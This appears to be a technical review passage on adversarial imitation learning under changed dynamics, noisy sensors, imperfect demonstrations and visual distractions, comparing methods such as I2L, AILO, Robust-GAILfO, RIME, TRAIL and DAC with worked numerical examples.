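In the ice example, a tenth of the probability moves from "upright" to "fallen", so d = 0.2 and the bound is 18. The actual loss is 4.74 of the 10 points available. The bound is loose here, but small mismatches can still cause large losses over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the learner loses about half of the 100 points available.

Viano and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but the loss in their supporting example grows only like 1/(1−γ). The bound is also not very informative for the simulated bodies that most experiments use, because their physics is deterministic and d reaches its maximum value of 2 as soon as a foot lands in different places in the two worlds, even a millimetre apart.

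### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

I2L, which stands for indirect imitation learning, avoids impossible targets by imitating only what the learner has already done. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train a critic to give high values to the expert's states and low values to the states in a small store of the learner's past trajectories.
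3. Score each trajectory by the critic's average value over its states, and keep the five best in the store.
4. Train an AIRL discriminator with the stored trajectories in the expert's place, and improve the policy on its reward.

The stored trajectories are feasible because the learner produced them in its own world. They also include actions, which AIRL needs and the expert's demonstration lacks.

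The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of states would have to move to match the other. This distance is useful when the two sets don't overlap. Suppose the expert always runs at 2 metres per second, one learner at 1 and another at 1.9. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum for both learners, but the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 0.1, so the critic can still rate the second learner as better.

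Gangwani and Peng derive the method from a lower bound on the objective of maximum entropy IRL. The bound involves the distance between state-action pairs, but the algorithm has to measure the distance between states because the expert's actions are missing.

Over eight random seeds, I2L usually learned faster than GAIL with D(s) when the dynamics differed. Tripling the hopper's joint friction lowered I2L's score from 2,751 to 2,084 and that of GAIL with D(s) from 2,130 to 810. I2L also generally did better than GAIL and AIRL with the expert's actions, which supports the view that those actions are of little use under new dynamics. The size of the store hardly mattered on HalfCheetah at half gravity, where a single trajectory was enough. But I2L depends on the learner producing some reasonable attempts by itself, and it still lost about half its score on Ant at half gravity.

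### Asking for the nearest feasible move

AILO, a method by Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, looks for a feasible substitute for each of the expert's moves. It trains a second policy, the advisor, to take an expert state and pick the action whose transition is most like the expert's.

1. Before training, fit a network that scores how close any transition is to the expert's transitions. The score is near 1 for familiar transitions and falls gradually as they become less similar.
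2. Train the advisor to choose actions in the expert's states that lead to high-scoring transitions in the learner's world.
3. Pair each expert state with the advisor's action, and use these pairs as demonstrations.
4. Train the learner to match the pairs in an adversarial game, with actions included.

The algorithm updates the advisor and the learner together. It reweights the learner's own experience to train the advisor, so the simulator doesn't have to be reset to the expert's states.

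On the diagonal path, the advisor recommends moving either up or right, since both end next to the expert's next square. Either move puts the learner on a square the expert never visited, where the advisor has no training. The learner has to learn how to get back, and it can because its training accounts for later rewards. The advisor alone has the usual weakness of cloning. On a walker at half gravity, it scored 0.17 relative to the expert's return in the original world, while the learner trained on its advice scored 0.81.

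Gangwani and colleagues tested five bodies with doubled mass, halved gravity or doubled joint friction, using six random seeds. AILO learned noticeably more efficiently in eight of the 15 combinations and performed comparably to the best alternative in the other seven. GAIfO learned nothing useful on the heavy walker. A version of GAIL that matched single states did better than GAIfO, as the diagonal example would suggest. But that version also limited how much information its discriminator could use, so matching single states may not explain the whole difference. No method made much progress with Ant at half gravity or with the heavy humanoid.

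### A second adversary

I2L and AILO produce a policy for the world in which the learner trains. Robust-GAILfO is for a learner that has to work somewhere else. During training, an opponent takes over the learner's body at random moments and does the most harmful thing it can. At each step, the learner's action goes ahead with probability α and the opponent's with probability 1−α. With D as the probability that a transition is the expert's, the objective is

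min over π, max over π_op, max over D: E_{π_E}[log D(s,s')] + E_mix[log(1 − D(s,s'))] − λH(π)

where π_op is the opponent's policy and "mix" means data from the shared control απ + (1−α)π_op.

The method therefore has two adversaries. The discriminator changes the learner's reward so that the learner comes to resemble the expert. The opponent interferes directly with the learner's movements, and it alone is meant to provide robustness to changed dynamics. With α = 1, the opponent never acts and the method is ordinary GAIfO, which still has the discriminator.

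Disturbing the actions in one simulator is equivalent to changing the simulator's dynamics. Write P for the simulator's dynamics, and let Q(s'|s) be the probability of reaching s' when the opponent acts in s. Now consider an altered world in which the learner acts alone, but its command has no effect with probability 1−α and the next state comes from Q instead. The probability of reaching s' is

Σ_a π(a|s) × [α P(s'|s,a) + (1−α) Q(s'|s)] = α Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) + (1−α) Q(s'|s)

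The right-hand side is the probability under shared control in the original simulator, and it equals the left-hand side because Q doesn't depend on the learner's action. Each sequence of states therefore has the same probability in both cases, and so does each return, provided that the reward depends only on states. Training against the worst opponent in a single simulator thus prepares the learner for the worst world in a set. In the 2020 paper, the set is larger and the disturbance can lead to any state. For that set, the equivalence holds in only one direction, because an opponent can cause only the transitions that some available action can cause.

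The ice example shows how this helps. The learner trains on the dry floor with recordings from the ice, and the opponent always lunges when it gets control. The table gives the learner's policy that makes the shared behaviour match the expert's states, and the return that policy earns when the learner later acts alone.

| Opponent in control | Learner's own lunges | Return on the dry floor | Return on ice |
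|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 5.26 | 3.69 |
| 5% of steps | 5.3% | 6.79 | 4.30 |
| 10% of steps | 0% | 10 | 5.26 |

Without an opponent, the learner causes all the falls itself, and on ice it then falls both on purpose and by accident. When the opponent acts as often as the ice causes slips, it accounts for all the falls in the recordings, and the learner can step every time. Viano and colleagues prove this for a similar three-state example, where setting α = 1 − d/2 removes the loss entirely. But their general bound for the robust method exceeds the bound without an opponent by an amount proportional to 1−α. In grid experiments, the robust method did much better than the standard method as the mismatch grew, though it sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise.

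The adversarial version has a weaker theoretical basis. Like Ho and Ermon, the 2022 derivation lets the policy move before the cost player, but Ho and Ermon's argument requires an objective that is concave in the cost, and taking the worst case over opponents breaks this condition. In the full three-way game, the opponent may also gain by acting so well that the learner falls less often than the expert, since this also makes the learner easy to recognise.

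### Choosing how often the opponent acts

If α is too high, the set of worlds doesn't include the one where the policy will run, and if it is too low, the learner becomes overcautious. In principle, an engineer could run a safe policy in both the simulator and the real environment, estimate how much the two environments differ, and calculate α from that.

This guarantee doesn't apply directly to simulated bodies. Every world in the set behaves exactly like the simulator with probability α, but a robot with heavier legs behaves slightly differently on every step, so it is strictly outside the set for any α above zero. Any benefit for such a robot comes from practice at recovering from disturbances.

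Viano and colleagues therefore chose α by trial. They recorded ten state-only demonstrations on standard simulated bodies, then trained learners on versions with half to twice the mass or joint friction. They tried seven values of α from 0.9 to 0.999, with three random seeds each, and tested the trained policies in the expert's world. With the best value for each case, the robust method beat GAIfO in 36 of 40 combinations of body and training world. The exceptions were a hopper with reduced friction and a swimmer with reduced mass.

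This comparison favours the robust method, because the best of seven attempts will often beat a single attempt by luck. A repeat of the comparison with fresh seeds showed no sign of this bias, but it covered only a simple navigation task. Two details of the main results suggest that luck played some part. The robust method also won in all eight cases with no mismatch, where it had nothing to correct, and two sets of runs on the unmodified HalfCheetah picked different best values, 0.999 and 0.98.

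Choosing α also requires some access to the deployment environment. Testing one trained policy for each value takes far less interaction with that environment than training from scratch, but even a few trials of a bad policy could damage a physical robot.

### Practising in several worlds

An engineer who can vary the simulator can also let the learner practise in several versions of it. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents RIME, a method that does this with a separate expert for each version. A single discriminator compares the learner's behaviour in each version with each expert's. For each action, the learner receives the lowest of the rewards from these comparisons, so closely resembling one expert can't make up for differing from another.

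They justify this design by arguing that a policy's combined occupancy measure over several worlds need not identify the policy, but it does in the states the policy visits. The policy is the same in every world, so dividing the combined frequency of each state-action pair by the combined frequency of the state recovers the policy. The difficulty is instead that the experts act differently in the same state, so no single policy can match them all.

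They trained learners at 50% and 150% of normal gravity, or at those two and 100%, and tested them at intervals of 5% across the whole range. The results for the hopper were:

| Method | Two worlds, average | Two worlds, worst | Three worlds, average | Three worlds, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 | 2,332 | 3,164 | 2,316 |
| GAIL, one discriminator for all data | 1,798 | 959 | 2,905 | 2,290 |
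| Cloning | 1,130 | 649 | 799 | 448 |

When both methods trained in two worlds, RIME did far better than GAIL at the gravities between them. Adding a third world with a middle gravity brought GAIL's worst result almost level with RIME's, so much of the benefit on this task came from more varied practice. On the walker, however, RIME kept a large lead even with three worlds. Its worst result was 4,821, compared with 2,544 for GAIL.

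A learner that had demonstrations from several experts but practised in only one world was more robust than ordinary GAIL, but still did poorly in many of the other worlds. These experiments used the experts' actions, although Chae and colleagues found that RIME also coped well with changed dynamics without those actions. RIME's main drawback is that it needs an expert for each sampled world, and the main experiments used 50 trajectories from each expert.

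### From simulation to real robots

Takebayashi and colleagues ran the most direct recent test on a real robot, using a feasibility-weighted version of GAIfO that gives less weight to expert transitions unlike any the learner has experienced. The demonstrations, training and deployment each took place in a different environment. People used a hand-held device to demonstrate reaching for and picking up an object, a simulated four-legged robot learned from 30 of these recordings, and the policy then ran on a real Unitree Go2. Some recordings included movements that were deliberately too fast or too steeply tilted for the robot.

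In simulation, with the object in random positions, the weighted method succeeded in 86% of trials and GAIfO in 35%. On the real robot, it succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and GAIfO in 6. Another method that weights demonstrations, but was designed to detect poor ones, also succeeded in 6. The learner's job was easier than the full task because a policy trained beforehand handled the walking, and the learner chose only speeds, tilt and when to close the gripper.

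The weights take time to become useful. In the earlier simulated test with a moving point and demonstrations at two speeds, the average weight of possible transitions rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000, while that of impossible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14. Burnwal and colleagues describe an alternative that discards impossible demonstrations, using a model that predicts the action behind each transition or outputs "None" if no action could produce it.

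Other robotics projects change what the discriminator compares. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) adapts human recordings to the robot's body, then trains a humanoid with D(s). *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) shows the discriminator only some of the joints, so the rest of the body can move differently from the reference. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces body poses with physical quantities such as contact forces and the motion of the centre of mass, and its simulated reference motions come from an optimiser instead of a person. With this discriminator, the humanoid could survive pushes 16.7% stronger 80% of the time, and recovered in 47.9% less time, than with one that judged poses. So a discriminator can improve resistance to pushes if its inputs describe balance well, even though it doesn't search for harmful disturbances.

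Disturbances during training can also help without a discriminator. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker to find weaknesses in a humanoid's policy and reports significantly better motion on real robots. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) adds randomly chosen, state-dependent forces at the joints. These forces can act on every step, so they seem to mimic the effect of a wrong mass or friction more closely than an opponent that occasionally replaces the learner's action.

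*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) use only recorded data, with no practice, to prepare a policy for the worst dynamics in a set. *Demo-JEPA* (2026) turns a video demonstration into a series of subgoals instead of matching individual transitions, and the robot plans its own way to each subgoal with a model of its own dynamics. With this approach, the learner on the grid would aim for squares along the diagonal but could take more than one move to reach each.

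## Does imitation hold up under noise, poor demonstrations and distracting features?

Imitation can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. A humanoid's sensors may give wrong readings, the person in its recordings may have limped, or its discriminator may rely on the background of a video instead of the walk. Removing the expert's actions from the discriminator's input may help with some kinds of poor demonstrations, but it otherwise does little about these problems.

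### Noisy sensors

GAIL normally trains the policy on accurate states. With a noisy sensor, the body is in state s but the policy receives s + δ, which may be a combination of joint angles that never occurred in training. If the policy's action changes sharply between nearby states, a small sensor error can produce a very different motor command. The GAIL objective does not discourage such sharp changes.

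A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. It is locally Lipschitz if this holds for inputs within a certain radius of each other. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) proposed making the discriminator smooth in this sense in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, arguing that a smooth reward leads to a smooth policy.

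They prove part of the argument. Let the reward have constant L, let the state have N dimensions, and let Q(s,a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Let C be, roughly, the factor by which a small disturbance can grow in one step when the learner acts optimally. Then the slope of Q with respect to the state is at most

√N × L × (1 + γC + (γC)² + …)

With γ = 0.99, the sum is about 9 for C = 0.9 and 100 for C = 1, but it is infinite for C = 1.02, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The sum may well be infinite for a humanoid so close to falling that a slight extra lean determines whether it recovers.

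There is no proof that a smooth Q gives a smooth policy, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose that at position s, going right has value s and going left has value −s. Both values change smoothly, but the best action switches abruptly at s = 0. An entropy bonus makes the switch more gradual, but with the weight of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon used on Reacher, misreading the position by 0.002 at s = 0 can still raise the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.98. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

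For each state-action pair in a training batch, the method searches for the small change to the state that most alters the discriminator's output, then penalises the difference in output. Another version applies a similar penalty directly to the policy's action probabilities, which avoids the gap in the argument.

Memarian and colleagues trained both versions, one with a smooth discriminator and one with a smooth policy, on a simulated walker, hopper and HalfCheetah, then added Gaussian noise to every dimension of the state at test time. Both scored well above ordinary GAIL and also beat versions of GAIL trained with noise. The second comparison is more convincing for the smooth policy, because the rival policy had also trained on noisy states. In the smooth discriminator's test, only the rival's discriminator received noise during training. The one failure was on HalfCheetah, where smoothing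 the discriminator brought no gain when the researchers capped the disturbance to each dimension separately.

The penalty varies only the state, so it would work equally well for a discriminator that doesn't take actions as input. But leaving out the actions doesn't make a discriminator smooth. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) found that the discriminator in adversarial motion priors, which scores transitions without actions, was neither smooth nor stable. The policy also still depends on its own sensor readings, whatever inputs the discriminator received during training.

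### Deliberate attacks

Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the same way. Suppose a predicted position is the sum of 97 readings, each off by 0.05. The sum typically shifts by about 0.5 if the errors have random signs, but by 4.85 if an attacker gives them all the same sign.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared cloning with a GAIL-style learner on recordings of a car at city intersections. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and nearby traffic, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 steps. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.05 and searched for the most harmful combination of changes using ten gradient steps. The table gives the error in metres at the end of the path.

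| Model | No attack, average | Attack, crossing 1 | Attack, crossing 2 | Attack, crossing 3 | Attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 0.05 | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Cloning, transformer | 0.06 | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| GAIL-style, simple network | 0.05 | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

Each model was best at one crossing, and their averages were almost identical. A weaker, one-step attack caused errors of about 1.9 metres in nearly every case, but 2.95 metres for the GAIL-style learner at the second crossing.

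In this offline comparison, the GAIL-style learner trained only on recordings, with a cloning loss alongside the adversarial one, and the predictions never steered the car. It therefore lacked the practice that gives GAIL its main advantage, and the test couldn't show whether a policy would recover after a wrong move. The results do suggest that an adversarial loss by itself gives no protection. The size of the errors is harder to interpret, because the same limit of 0.05 applied to every quantity whatever its units. Five centimetres is a small error in another car's position, but if the lane's curvature is measured in inverse metres, an error of 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

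Cloned robot policies are fragile too. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), attackers with full access to the policy cut average task success by at least 65% for all five cloning methods tested. Neither study isolates the effect of removing actions from a discriminator. There is little reason to expect an effect, since the attack alters the policy's input after training, when the discriminator is no longer used.

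### Copying the expert's faults

A learner that solves the GAIL game matches the demonstrations, including their faults. Suppose a third of the recordings come from the humanoid expert that never falls and earns 10 points, and the rest from the humanoid that sometimes falls and then lies still, which earns 5.26. GAIL can match this mixture exactly, and it then earns the average score of the demonstrations, 6.84, however many such recordings it has.

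An early remedy was to rate the data. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use a confidence score r(x), the probability that a state-action pair x came from an optimal policy. If p(x) is the frequency of x in the demonstrations and α is the share of optimal data, Bayes' rule gives the frequency under the optimal policy:

p_opt(x) = r(x) × p(x) / α

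GAIL can therefore aim at the optimal policy if each demonstrated pair gets the weight r/α:

min over π, max over D: E_demo[(r/α) × log D(x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x))]

For example, suppose that in a single state a good expert chooses two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a bad expert chooses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and each supplies half the data. The two actions then appear equally often in the demonstrations. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so their weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and their weighted frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, which match the good expert's probabilities.

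Scoring takes human effort, so Wu and colleagues assume that only some pairs have scores. Their method 2IWIL trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then runs the weighted game. Their other method, IC-GAIL, leaves the demonstrations unchanged and mixes poor data into the learner's data in the same proportion as in the demonstrations. If the two mixtures match, the learner's own behavior must match the optimal part of the demonstrations.

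The researchers tested both methods on five simulated bodies. The data came in equal amounts from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, and 20% of the pairs had scores (four of 20 on the hopper). Both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a large margin, though the gains were smaller on the walker, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four of the five bodies. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm on the one body tested. However, the scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from people, whose mistakes may be less random than the added noise.

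The IC-GAIL experiments also departed from the method's theory. In theory, the learner's share of the mixture should have been about a third, but that makes learning slow, so Wu and colleagues raised it to 0.7. They acknowledge that this biases the objective, and the bias is large, because an exact solution of the altered game would match data that is only 48% optimal. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the method did so well.

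Bayes' rule works the same way whether x is a state or a transition, so this remedy does not need actions. Without the remedy, a policy trained with a state-only discriminator copies a limp in the demonstrations as faithfully as one whose discriminator also receives actions, because the limp is visible in the body's positions.

### Working out who is skilled

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, need almost no scores because they use differences between demonstrators. They assume that each demonstrator mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different, unknown proportions. Suppose one person's data is 90% good and another's is 10% good, and both supply equal amounts. A good pair then has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, and a bad pair has a 10% chance. A classifier that predicts who produced a pair therefore also provides information about the pair's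 quality. The method alternates between estimating the quality of each pair and estimating the skill of each person.

The names alone don't show which of the two behaviours is good, so an expert has to judge at least one example. If all the demonstrators are equally skilled, the names contain no information. In simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal data, even when no demonstrator's data was more than 15% optimal. The method assumes that demonstrators share the same bad behaviour, which is a strong assumption because real drivers have their own bad habits. Pan and colleagues also note that a learner maximising these quality scores may concentrate on a few highly rated pairs, as the walker did when it learned to start every walk with the same foot.

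Two other recent papers warn against using an ordinary discriminator to decide which demonstrations to trust. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) points out that the discriminator is biased when expert data is scarce compared with supplementary data of mixed quality, as it often is. If there is one expert state-action pair for every 99 others, the best classifier gives a score of only 0.02 to a pair that is twice as common in the expert's data as in the rest. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) notes that weighting data by its similarity to the expert's gives too little weight to good actions in states the expert never visited. Its method instead estimates whether an action is better than what the current policy would do.

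### Erratic experts

Random mistakes may do less harm than consistent ones. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) trained learners to reach any requested goal in four simulated tasks, such as moving through four rooms or stacking blocks. Their method, goalGAIL, combines a discriminator's reward with a reward for reaching the goal. It also learns from failed attempts by treating a state the learner reached as if it had been the goal.

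Ding and colleagues made the experts erratic by replacing between 10% and 50% of their actions with random ones, depending on the task, and adding noise to the other actions on three of the tasks. Adding cloning to learning from the goal reward then barely helped, whereas the methods with a discriminator still benefited from the demonstrations. They suggest that a discriminator can reward any transition "in the right direction" without requiring one exact action.

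A small calculation supports this. Suppose an expert on a grid acts randomly 40% of the time and otherwise moves towards the goal. It moves in the correct direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Against a learner that picks each direction with equal probability, the best discriminator gives a reward of 1.34 for the correct direction and 0.34 for the others, which clearly favours the correct one. But a learner that solved the game exactly would also move in the correct direction only 70% of the time. In goalGAIL, the goal reward has nine times the weight of the discriminator's reward, so it can make the learner better than the expert. The cloning method also had the goal reward, so this doesn't explain why the discriminator did better than cloning.

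goalGAIL's discriminator can judge transitions without seeing actions, but it is unclear whether this helped in the test with erratic experts, because Ding and colleagues compared discriminator inputs in a separate experiment. The closest evidence is still the finding by Orsini and colleagues that leaving out actions helped with human demonstrations, and they suspected that a timing problem was the reason.

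### Winning on irrelevant details

Early in training, the most obvious difference between the expert's data and the learner's may be the expert's greater skill at the task. As the learner improves, that difference shrinks, and the discriminator has to rely more on details unrelated to the task. The learner can't control some of these, such as the lighting or the starting positions of objects. If the lighting alone identifies every image from the learner, the reward is zero whatever the learner does.

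D(s), D(s,s') and D(s,a) all receive any such detail in an image, so removing the actions cannot hide it. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found the problem in discriminators that saw only single images. A simulated robot arm had to lift a red block after watching 100 human demonstrations. Adding two blocks irrelevant to the task made GAIL fail, because the discriminator memorised where the blocks started in each demonstration.

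Two checks support this explanation. When the learner's runs started from block positions that appeared in the demonstrations, GAIL did much better. And when the researchers gave the discriminator 25 new demonstrations, it classified them as the learner's, while its scores for the old ones approached 1.

Żołna and colleagues tried smoothing the discriminator with spectral normalisation, a standard way to limit how sharply a network's output can change, but imitation still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator has to respond to the red block's position, so it can't simply become insensitive to block positions.

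Their method, TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. These are the first ten images of each run, from both the expert and the learner. The arm has hardly moved by then, so any difference between the expert's images and the learner's is irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, which makes it unlearn those differences. TRAIL also ends a run early when the discriminator's score stays high for ten steps, so that successful images remain more common in the expert's data than in the learner's.

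The next table shows the best average reward, out of a maximum of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods end runs early. "Varied images" means the researchers randomly changed the brightness, cropping and other properties of the images during training.

| Task | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| One block, varied images | 165 | 155 |
| One block, original images | 115 | 165 |
| Two extra blocks, varied images | 30 | 180 |
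| Two extra blocks, original images | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL and varied images worked only in combination. TRAIL also depends on the early images containing the distraction, so it would not help with a shadow that appears halfway through every demonstration.

Success on an easy task doesn't prove that the discriminator has learned anything useful. The researchers also trained learners on a fixed reward of 1 for every expert image and 0 for every learner image, as a discriminator would give if it relied entirely on an irrelevant clue. These learners learned nothing on the task with the extra blocks, but on the task with one block they still earned about half as much as TRAIL, because their training data included the expert's recordings.

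### Videos from a different-looking world

The clue is even easier to find when the expert's videos come from another camera, room or robot. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) presents DisentanGAIL, a method that limits how much information the discriminator has about an image's origin. It compresses each image into a short code, then estimates how much the code reveals about the origin, measured as mutual information. If there are two equally likely sources, a code that always identifies the right one carries one bit of information about the origin.

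The limit is just under one bit for the demonstrations and the learner's attempts, so the discriminator can't rely entirely on appearance. A limit of zero would be too strict, because good and clumsy performances should look different. The limit is close to zero for videos in which neither the expert nor the learner attempts the task, since any difference there must be irrelevant. As in TRAIL, the discriminator learns what to ignore from data without any task behaviour.

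Scores in the next table run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert. The learner's body and surroundings both differed from the expert's.

| Task | No limits | DisentanGAIL without the task-free videos | DisentanGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Pushing an object | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Striking a ball | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

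These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so they don't show how reliably the method keeps a good policy. The success also didn't carry over to a later test in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024), where DisentanGAIL scored 28 although only the lighting differed. Two other methods scored 65 and 18, even with varied images. The paper's own method, C-LAIfO, trains the discriminator's features to stay the same when an image's appearance changes, and it scored 895. With a larger visual mismatch, its score fell to 509 and varied widely between runs, though it still beat the others. None of the four methods used the expert's actions, so the differences in score came from how they handled the images.

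With C-LAIfO, someone has to anticipate which changes of appearance matter. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino et al., 2025) instead removes most of the appearance before the images reach the discriminator. The method compares the logarithm of each pixel's brightness with its value in the previous frame and records +1 for a clear rise, −1 for a clear fall and 0 otherwise. Doubling the light in the room adds the same amount to both logarithms, so the result doesn't change. A discriminator then classifies transitions between codes computed from these images. The method worked in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks with different colours and lighting.

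This method would probably not stop a discriminator from memorising the positions of extra blocks, because it shifts one of the two frames by a pixel to keep stationary objects from vanishing, which leaves the blocks' outlines visible. A moving shadow would also show up.

Cloning has no discriminator to distract, and the extra blocks barely affected it in the TRAIL experiments. But a cloned policy can still learn to rely on irrelevant objects. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence of this in a widely used cloning method, and describes visual robustness as unresolved even in large pretrained robot policies that take images and language as input.

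## What goes wrong in training, and can the discriminator be replaced?

Adversarial training often goes wrong even when the demonstrations are good and contain nothing distracting. The discriminator may become too accurate to guide the learner, the two networks may keep adjusting to each other without settling, and the learner may need millions of steps in the environment. Some researchers have reduced these problems while keeping the adversarial game, and others have removed the discriminator.

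### Flat rewards and oscillation

GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), so if the discriminator can always tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, the learner gets almost zero reward for every action. *NEAR* adds that the rewards keep shifting because the discriminator changes whenever the policy does. In its test of adversarial motion priors (AMP) on a stylised walk, the policy's performance fluctuated throughout training and had got worse by 16 million samples.

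GAIL's reward formula causes part of the flatness. If D is 0.002 for one action and 0.001 for another, GAIL's rewards are almost equal, whereas log D gives −6.2 and −6.9, which clearly favours the first action. No formula helps, however, if the discriminator's output no longer reflects how close the learner is to the expert.

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) uses control theory to study the oscillation. It proves that GAIL cannot, in general, settle at the expert's policy, because the entropy bonus pushes the learner away from it even when D is ½ everywhere. The proof is correct, but the bonus probably explains little of the oscillation. In the earlier one-state example, a bonus with weight 0.001 moves the resting point only from 0.8 to 0.7996. Swings are more likely when one network reacts late to the other, as with the walker that overcorrects from left-foot to right-foot starts.

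Their remedy also addresses such swings. It subtracts (k/2)(D − ½)² from the discriminator's objective, which pulls its output towards ½. In the one-state example, when the learner picks each action half the time, setting k = 10 changes the best outputs from 0.615 and 0.286 to about 0.533 and 0.438. The right action still earns the higher reward, but the gap between the two rewards falls from 0.62 to 0.19, so the policy is less likely to overshoot.

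The full theory also requires a correction to the policy's objective, but Luo and colleagues leave it out because it depends on the expert's unknown policy. The practical version therefore has no convergence guarantee, though it worked well. When it was added to a strong variant of GAIL, the hopper reached its final score five times faster and the range of oscillation on Ant shrank about tenfold. Added to the original GAIL, it raised the Ant score from 2,087 to 2,411, level with the expert, and reduced the standard deviation from 187 to 21. Cloning scored at least as high on the other four bodies in that comparison, so the penalty makes GAIL more reliable but not necessarily better than the alternatives.

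### Reusing old experience

GAIL can learn most simulated control tasks from four demonstrations with 200 recorded transitions in total, but Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that it may need up to 25 million practice steps. Much of this practice is wasted because GAIL updates its policy using only the current policy's experience, which it then discards. Their method, DAC, stores all the learner's experience and trains both networks on samples from it. DAC needed about a tenth as many steps on average.

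The store contains data from old policies, so the discriminator is no longer trained to compare the expert with the current policy alone. Suppose the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and the learner now does the same, but half of the store comes from an earlier policy that took it with probability 0.6. The stored frequency is then 0.7. The best discriminator gives rewards of 0.76 for action 1 and 0.51 for action 2, which pushes the learner away from the expert's policy even though it already matches it. Weighting each sample to reflect how likely the current policy is to produce it could correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues omitted them and still got good results.

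### How the reward's sign changes behaviour

Researchers have used several formulas to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Three common ones give these values:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| log D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

All three increase with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order. They can still favour very different policies when runs can end early, because the usual implementations give no reward after a run ends.

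Suppose a run ends when the humanoid falls, γ = 0.99, and D = ½ at every step. Under GAIL's formula, a ten-step run earns 6.6 and an endless run earns 69.3. A humanoid that stays upright forever but moves nothing like the expert, with D = 0.1 at every step, earns 10.5, which is more than one that copies the expert perfectly for ten steps and then falls. With log D as the reward, the ten-step run earns −6.6 and the endless run earns −69.3, so the humanoid does best by falling immediately.

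AIRL's reward is still biased, even though it can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner and most rewards are negative, so the learner may do best by ending its runs quickly.

A reward that is never negative does harm when the task is to reach a goal, because the learner can earn more by delaying than by copying the expert. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, but a learner could go from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. Suppose the learner already matches the expert, so D is ½ on the expert's two moves and 0 on the move back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 0.693 + 0.99 × 0.693 = 1.38. The detour earns 2.05, because the move back earns nothing but lets the learner collect the reward for the first move twice.

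### The absorbing-state correction

GAIL's theory compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state over an infinitely long run, so a run that ends is missing some of the visits the theory counts. DAC fills in the missing visits by adding an absorbing state, which the learner enters when a run ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's and the learner's data, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. To mark it, DAC adds one number to the state vector, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere.

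In the detour example, a learner that matches the expert now has D = ½ in the absorbing state as well. The direct route earns a reward of 0.693 on every step forever, for a discounted total of 69.3. The detour earns the same reward except on the one move back, so its total is 68.6, and it is no longer better than the direct route.

The correction also removes the incentive to fall. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data. If D = 0.01 in that state, the reward log D is −4.6 for every step after the fall. A run that falls after ten steps then scores −423, far worse than the −69.3 for staying upright.

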